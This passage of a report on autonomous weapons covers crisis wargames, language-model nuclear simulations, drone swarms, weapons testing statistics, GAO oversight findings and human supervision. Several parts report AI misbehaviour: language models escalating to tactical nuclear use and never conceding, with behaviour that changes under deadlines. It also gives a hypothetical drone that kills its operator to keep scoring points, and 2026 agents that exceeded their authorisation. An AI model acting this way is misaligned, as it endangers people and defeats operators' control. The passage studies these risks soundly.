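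The signalling result is troubling because a player who shows determination by giving machines more freedom also gives up some ability to back down. But RAND called its work exploratory and recommended more games. One wargame can reveal how a crisis could get out of control, but not how often that would happen in real crises, especially since people have to decide in advance what the imaginary machines will do.

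CSIS later ran crisis games with a stronger design. *Algorithmic Stability* describes a randomised trial in early 2023 whose players had at least ten years of national security experience. The organisers varied how much players knew about a rival power's use of AI. This isolates the effect of uncertainty about the rival's AI, but it doesn't test RAND's finding about the speed of autonomous weapons.

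Other warnings about instability rest on reasoning rather than experiments. The Arms Control Association warns that small, stealthy or very low-flying weapons could make a disarming surprise attack easier. A government that feared for its nuclear forces or command systems might then feel pressure to act first. James Johnson of the Middlebury Institute argued in 2020 that even software that only advises leaders would be fundamentally destabilising if it replaced human empathy, intuition and critical thinking. This may be too sweeping, since advice can also slow a leader down, for example when it includes a timely warning that a satellite is faulty.

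### Language models in nuclear crises

The most elaborate recent wargame, reported in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), used language models instead of human players. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

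In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, a category that included threats, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Setting a deadline raised GPT-5.2's use of tactical nuclear weapons from 17% of its games to all of them. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won 75% with one. A developer who had tested it only without deadlines might have thought it safely restrained.

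All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulations. A model deliberately chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that imitated accidents and unauthorised acts. The rule gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of becoming more extreme, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was unintended.

The scoring helps explain the high numbers. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game, so models had a reason to escalate and little reason to concede. The rules don't explain everything, since GPT-5.2 held back in the games without deadlines and lost. With only 21 games and no human players for comparison, the 95% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear attack.

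*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and found much less nuclear use. Researchers from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI put 151 scenarios to eight models, varying the country and the wording and asking each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, making up 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

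Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in this study, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games in Payne's study. The newer version may be more cautious, but the tests were also very different, because this study had models answer one question and Payne's had them fight a long contest for territory.

| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A contest over many turns | One multiple-choice question at a time |
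| Size | 3 models, 21 games | 8 models, about 380,000 answers |
| Nuclear use | Tactical use in 95% of games | Under 2% of each model's escalation answers |
| Main weakness | Few games, and rules that reward escalation | No back-and-forth with an opponent |

Another problem in the second study was unstable advice. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. The study had no human baseline, so it can't show whether experts would have been more consistent.

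Neither study tested a weapon. The results matter more for AI that advises commanders during a crisis, and they are a good reason not to let a language model decide how far a conflict should go. They provide little evidence about whether a drone with a narrow task, such as hunting radars, would cause escalation, because its software compares signals and images and does not reason about nuclear strategy.

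### Cheap swarms as weapons of mass killing

A government that wants to massacre civilians can already use artillery, bombs or gas. Autonomous drones could reduce the number of people it needs. If each drone needs a pilot, attacking with 1,000 at once takes 1,000 pilots, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. If the drones find their own victims, a small team could launch them. Cheap drones might also give a terrorist group with no air force a way to attack a crowd.

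Suppose that half of 1,000 small drones reach a city, half of those find and hit a person, and 80% of the hits are fatal. The attack would kill 200 people. With 10,000 drones and the same rates, it would kill 2,000. The rates would probably fall as people took shelter and defenders learned to respond, but many cities have little defence against small drones.

No swarm that selected its own human victims is publicly known to have killed people on this scale. The technology it would need is becoming familiar, since drones in Ukraine already follow targets despite jamming and some Russian ones reportedly search for targets. But a large raid on a defended city doesn't automatically cause mass casualties, even with drones far more powerful than the small ones in the example. The Russian attack on Kyiv on 2 December, which included jet-powered drones, killed ten people.

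American policy can only partly reduce this danger. Deliberately killing civilians is illegal with any weapon, so no senior review could lawfully approve it, and Pentagon policy doesn't bind foreign armies or terrorist groups. The United States could still make such attacks easier if it developed cheap, reliable software for hunting people and somebody stole or copied it. This is a reason to guard the software closely and to be especially strict about weapons that target people, but a much weaker reason to reject a drone that can recognise only military radars.

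### Weapons that stop obeying

Scharre uses "loss of control" to mean that an autonomous system no longer behaves as its operator intended. A broken radio or a programming error can be enough to cause this, even if the system has no goals of its own. He compares an armed weapon that ignores commands to a mad guard dog. Troops would have to keep away from the weapon even if it never attacked, so it could close off an area as a minefield does, though a drone could do this only until its fuel ran out.

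In 2023, a U.S. Air Force officer described a thought experiment in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator because the operator kept stopping it from destroying targets and earning points. The officer first said this had happened in a simulation, but later explained that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

The thought experiment illustrates a real design problem. If engineers reward software for destroying targets but not for obeying the operator, it may score higher by disobeying. But the example is hypothetical, so it is not evidence that a weapon has behaved this way and should not be listed as an accident.

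In 2026 AI companies disclosed real cases in which software agents went beyond what they were authorised to do, but those agents were not weapons. The risk of similar behaviour in a weapon depends on what its software can do. A program that only matches radar signals cannot plan ways to get around its operator. A general-purpose agent that could assign missions, launch drones and change their instructions could go wrong in many more ways and affect a whole fleet. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have put such an agent in charge of weapons.

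## Whether testing and human supervision can catch failures in time

A military can catch a weapon's faults before a war by testing it, or during a war by having someone watch it and step in. Testing finds common faults but often misses rare ones. Supervision works only if the supervisor has a radio link to the weapon, has enough time to step in, and does not trust the machine completely. Limits on where, when and what a weapon may attack do not require a supervisor, and they reduce the amount of testing the weapon needs.

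### How many trials it takes to rule out a rare failure

Suppose the radar-hunting drone attacks the wrong object on one flight in 10,000. In 1,000 test flights, the Air Force would have about a 90% chance of seeing no mistakes, and it might conclude that the drone never makes any.

If *p* is the true failure rate and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the failure rate at which such a long clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

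(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At that confidence level, 300 trials without a failure put the rate below about 1 in 100. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials, or just over four years at 20 flights a day with no days off.

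Every failure during the trials raises the number.

| Wrong attacks during the trials | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

Testers have to decide beforehand how many trials to run and how many failures to allow. If they keep flying after each failure until the results look good, they can no longer claim 95% confidence.

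The test would also fail many weapons that are safer than the standard requires. A drone that errs on one flight in 20,000 is twice as safe as required but has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 flights without a mistake. Even a drone ten times as safe as required would fail about a quarter of the time.

A drone may examine hundreds of objects on each flight, but testers can't count each object as an independent test, because objects on the same flight share the same weather, light and sensor. Suppose drones examine 100 objects on each of 300 flights without an error, for 30,000 results. If results from the same flight have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides that total by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. That leaves the equivalent of about 2,750 independent results, enough to show an error rate below about 1 in 900.

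Shared faults are even harder to rule out. If the Air Force launched 1,000 drones together on 30 occasions without a wrong attack, it would have 30,000 clean flights. But a fault that depends on the conditions of the day could affect every drone in a launch. The Air Force would have only 30 trials for that kind of fault, and the chance of a mass failure could still be almost 10% per launch.

Not every weapon needs a failure rate as low as 1 in 10,000. In a study for the Air Force, the National Academies, which advise the U.S. government on science, concluded that operators, as much as developers and testers, define how much testing is enough. They expected operators to compare a system that uses AI with how well they did the job before. If crews now hit the wrong object in one attack out of 100, about 300 trials without such an error, in the same conditions, would show that the software does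 better.

### Why a test may not resemble the war

These calculations assume that the war will resemble the trials. Weather, light, terrain, season, dust, camouflage, jamming, viewing angle, nearby civilians and the state of the sensor can all affect what a weapon detects. Ten such factors with five settings each produce nearly 9.8 million combinations. Testers can cover every pairing of settings from two different factors in fewer than 100 trials. Those trials could expose a fault that appears only when snow and a particular camouflage occur together, but they could miss one that also requires a low sun. Testers also cannot deliberately include a condition that nobody has thought of.

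An enemy also changes the conditions on purpose. Suppose a certain arrangement of metal sheets fools the drone and occurs by chance on one mission in 50,000. More likely than not, 30,000 trials would miss it, but an enemy who discovered it could use it on every mission. The Pentagon can employ its own people to look for such tricks, which is probably a better use of time than repeating ordinary flights. However, the number they find doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many remain.

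Software updates make old test results less useful, because 30,000 flights without a failure test only the version that flew them. The directive requires new tests after a change. Retraining an AI model on new pictures can alter how it classifies old ones, so engineers can't safely limit those tests to what they meant to change. If the Air Force updated the drone every month and flew 20 trials a day, each version would complete about 600 trials before being replaced. Even if none failed, they would show only that the version's failure rate was below 1 in 200. Slower updates would allow more testing but leave the drone vulnerable to known tricks for longer.

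### An Air Force program that was confidently wrong

In 2021 an experimental Air Force target-recognition program did well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with an angled view. When testers had it find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead, its accuracy was only about 25%. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, described the trial that December, and flyingpenguin's blog post *Subtle Tweak to AI Blows Up Missile Accuracy Test* quotes his account.

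The Air Force targeting program estimated its own reliability at 90%, though people sometimes describe that figure as the Air Force's view of its accuracy. In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed its training data.

A weapon's designers might use such an estimate as a safeguard, for example by having the weapon attack only when its confidence exceeded 80%. Under that rule, a program like this one could still have attacked many wrong objects. An operator who saw "90%" on a screen would have had little reason to hesitate.

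The trial also showed that testing can work, since it exposed the problem in an experimental program. Simpson did not think the Air Force should give up on using AI to detect targets. But a test helps only if someone acts on the result, and nobody had acted on the test results for Patriot's identification system before the 2003 war.

### What simulation can and cannot show

A computer might run 30,000 simulated flights overnight and repeat them after every update. The simulations can include scenes that would be dangerous or impossible to stage, such as a clinic beside a radar during an artillery attack. Engineers can also run recordings from real flights through new software to check whether it would have made the same choices.

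A simulator can't reveal the effect of something its makers left out. Suppose it represents 99 missions out of 100 correctly but gets something important wrong about the other one. Even after a billion simulated missions without a failure, the weapon could still fail on every real mission of that kind, so its real failure rate could be as high as 1 in 100. Only a better simulator or real-world trials could lower that figure.

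Engineers can at least use real flights to check the simulator. If it had predicted that the Air Force program's accuracy would collapse when the sensor and angle changed, they would have good reason to trust its other predictions. This check takes far fewer than 30,000 flights, but it is weakest for rare and extreme conditions because real flights seldom include them.

Artificial images cause a related problem. Defense One reported that researchers increasingly train recognition software on images that a computer has generated from real ones. If engineers also test the software on images from the same generator, a mistake in the generator will affect both the training and the tests. The software could learn to recognise a missile launcher by a detail that real launchers don't have and still pass those tests.

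### What the GAO found in ten AI projects

Testing should continue after a system enters service, because the enemy and the surroundings change. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report issued by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) on 14 October 2026, provides some evidence of how well prepared the Pentagon is for this. It examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026.

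GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one project. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which gives these results:

| Subject | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
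| Project requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | 4 had none |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had established them in guidance or begun to |

The six teams that identified risks may have been the more careful ones. A team that found none might have a safe project, or it might not have looked hard enough. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system, possibly because they were asked too early. KJZZ reported that some projects were in their first stages. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also told KJZZ that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding instructions. The rule is stricter for an autonomous weapon that needs the senior review, which must have a monitoring system before it is fielded.

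It is harder to say which of the ten projects were weapons. KJZZ called them "weapons and tools", and a photo caption on another copy of the same story described projects for target recognition and countering camouflage as weapons. GAO calls all ten "use cases", meaning specific situations in which someone uses AI. Software that finds a camouflaged vehicle can help someone aim a weapon without itself being a weapon.

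The Azerbaijani news agency Report summarised several of the projects. The Army plans to equip its future XM30 infantry fighting vehicle with sensors that find and track enemy drones. The Navy is putting automatic target recognition on uncrewed vessels, and Special Operations Command is developing a system called CHAOS that lets air and sea drones from different manufacturers work together. The other projects, which are less close to weapons, include AI agents for cyber operations and tools that help small Marine units make decisions. None of these descriptions shows that a project would select and attack targets by itself.

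GAO warned that ten projects can't represent the whole department, so we can't conclude that 30% of the Pentagon's AI projects have no monitoring plan. The answers still point to practical problems that could also affect weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Air Force said it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind contractors' proprietary models. Testers who don't know which pictures a model was trained on can't easily tell which conditions are missing from them. The Marine Corps said that the department's Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where much of the work on weapons is presumably done.

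The office that should help with such problems had only three people in post in February 2026, although a 2023 memo had authorised ten Responsible AI positions, including an ethicist. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council through which the armed forces share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration would have eased difficulties they had during that time.

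GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, KJZZ reported. In its 2022 plan, the Pentagon had already told the council to adopt a charter. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation that put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of the office in August 2025. The under secretary takes part in the senior review and could use independent advice from a fully staffed office.

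In a speech in January, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't behave quite as people intend. That may be a reasonable judgment for software that sorts supply requests, but for a weapon it depends on how often the weapon would attack the wrong target, which a rushed test can't establish.

### Whether a supervisor can step in

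If tests can't rule out a rare failure, a supervisor might still stop it. To do so, the supervisor needs a working link, enough time to act, and enough information to recognise the mistake. A simple formula shows how these combine:

share of wrong attacks stopped = *L* × *T* × *C*,

where *L* is the chance that the link works, *T* is the chance that there is enough time if it does, and *C* is the chance that the supervisor then recognises the mistake and acts. Suppose these are 80%, 75% and 70%. The supervisor would stop 42% of wrong attacks. Better training might raise *C* to 100%, but the supervisor would still stop only 60%, because training doesn't repair a radio link or slow a missile down.

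Results in a real war could be worse than these figures. An enemy is most likely to jam the link during a large attack, when the supervisor also has the least time. The supervisor may also repeat the machine's mistake if they see only its label for an object, as was largely the case for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

Designers also have to decide what a supervised weapon does when it loses its radio link to its human supervisor. If it stops attacking, an enemy can protect a target by jamming the link. If it continues, jamming makes it fully autonomous. A third option is to let it finish an attack it has already begun but start no new ones, which preserves much of the safeguard of human supervision and resembles the target lock on Ukrainian drones.

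A supervisor may also be unable to keep up with a large number of weapons. Suppose each drone in a swarm finds a possible target every ten minutes, and a supervisor needs 20 seconds to check it. Twenty drones would produce 120 alerts an hour, or 40 minutes of work. If the alerts came at random times, about two-thirds would arrive while the supervisor was busy with another one. With 50 drones, an hour's alerts would take 100 minutes to check, so at least 40% would go unchecked.

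An overloaded operator misses opportunities to attack if the drones are semi-autonomous, but fails to stop mistaken attacks if the drones are supervised. Nominal supervision of a large swarm may therefore prevent very few mistaken attacks, even if every drone has a perfect radio link.

The Pentagon could measure how often supervisors miss wrong attacks by planting mistakes in an exercise. To show with 95% confidence that supervisors miss fewer than one in 20, testers would need to plant about 60 mistakes, and the supervisors would have to catch all of them. That would take much less testing than 30,000 flights. But supervisors who see many mistakes in an afternoon may stay more alert than those who watch a reliable weapon for months and see none, so the exercise would probably make supervision look better than it is.

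### When people trust the machine too much

People and software can do very well together. In October 2021, Air & Space Forces Magazine described a test in which AI narrowed down a set of data and human analysts checked what it found. The AI alone achieved 44% precision and the analysts alone about 85%, but together they exceeded 95% and took only about an hour instead of more than five. This is good evidence for having people check a machine's suggestions. However, the analysts were already much better than the AI at the task, and they had far more time than someone watching a swarm would have.

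Automation bias can remove much of this benefit, because a person who accepts the machine's answer without checking it adds nothing. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this problem in an experiment with members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answers. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser was supposed to be.

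Participants who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was strongest among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the description of the adviser also affected how they responded.

If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course might make them trust a weapon too readily, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Horowitz and Kahn could randomly assign the advice but not participants' existing knowledge of AI, and those who knew most may have differed in other ways. The participants were also civilians, and their mistakes killed no one. An experienced crew might be more sceptical, or it might consider checking a waste of time after hundreds of correct alerts.

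Operators need training on a weapon's actual failures. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that service members need to understand a system's limits and recognise when leaving a decision to a machine would be inappropriate. An operator who knows that a program fails on overhead images can ignore its 90% confidence when it is judging one, whereas general advice to "stay alert" would be much less useful. But testers must find a failure before operators can be trained on it, so supervision can't fully compensate for poor testing.

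### Limits that work without a supervisor

Some safeguards reduce the harm from a fault even if nobody notices it. Before launch, an officer can restrict a weapon to a small area, a short time and a narrow type of target. The weapon can also be limited to one warhead and set to disarm itself when its time is up.

Limiting a drone's search area or number of warheads can reduce wrong attacks without better recognition software or a radio link. Suppose that a region contains 40 harmless objects per square kilometre and that a drone mistakes 0.1% of them for radars. If it carried enough warheads to attack everything it classified as a radar, it would encounter 10,000 harmless objects in a search of 250 square kilometres and wrongly attack about ten. In a search of 25 square kilometres, it would wrongly attack about one. With a single warhead, it could make at most one wrong attack in either search.

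A narrow target type also helps because the drone could be made to require both a military radar signal and a matching image before it attacks. If each check wrongly passed 1% of harmless objects and the errors were independent, only 0.01% would pass both. But under the same assumption, two checks that each detect 90% of real radars would together detect only 81%. The errors might not be independent, since a civilian radar that sends a similar signal may also look similar.

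Limits can also greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the Air Force will accept one wrong attack in 100 missions. If the search area contains 100 harmless objects, the drone can misidentify at most 1 in 10,000 of them, and showing this takes about 30,000 independent examinations without an error. If the officer chooses an area with only ten harmless objects, the drone can misidentify 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 examinations to show. The Air Force would have to test the drone in conditions like those in the chosen area, which is much easier than preparing it for every environment.

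The limits on time and area also need testing, but a clock and a boundary are much simpler than software that recognises vehicles. The boundary is weaker than the clock because an enemy could send false satellite signals that make a drone's navigation system place it inside its area after it has left. A second method of navigation would help, and a small fuel tank would limit how far the drone could fly regardless of any false signals.

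Limiting the area where a weapon may attack does not protect an ambulance that drives into that area after launch, or a radar crew that tries to surrender there. Tight limits also make the weapon less useful. A mobile launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can leave a circle with a five-kilometre radius in under eight minutes. If the commander's information is half an hour old, the drone needs a much larger area to have a good chance of finding the launcher, and it will pass over many more things it must not attack.
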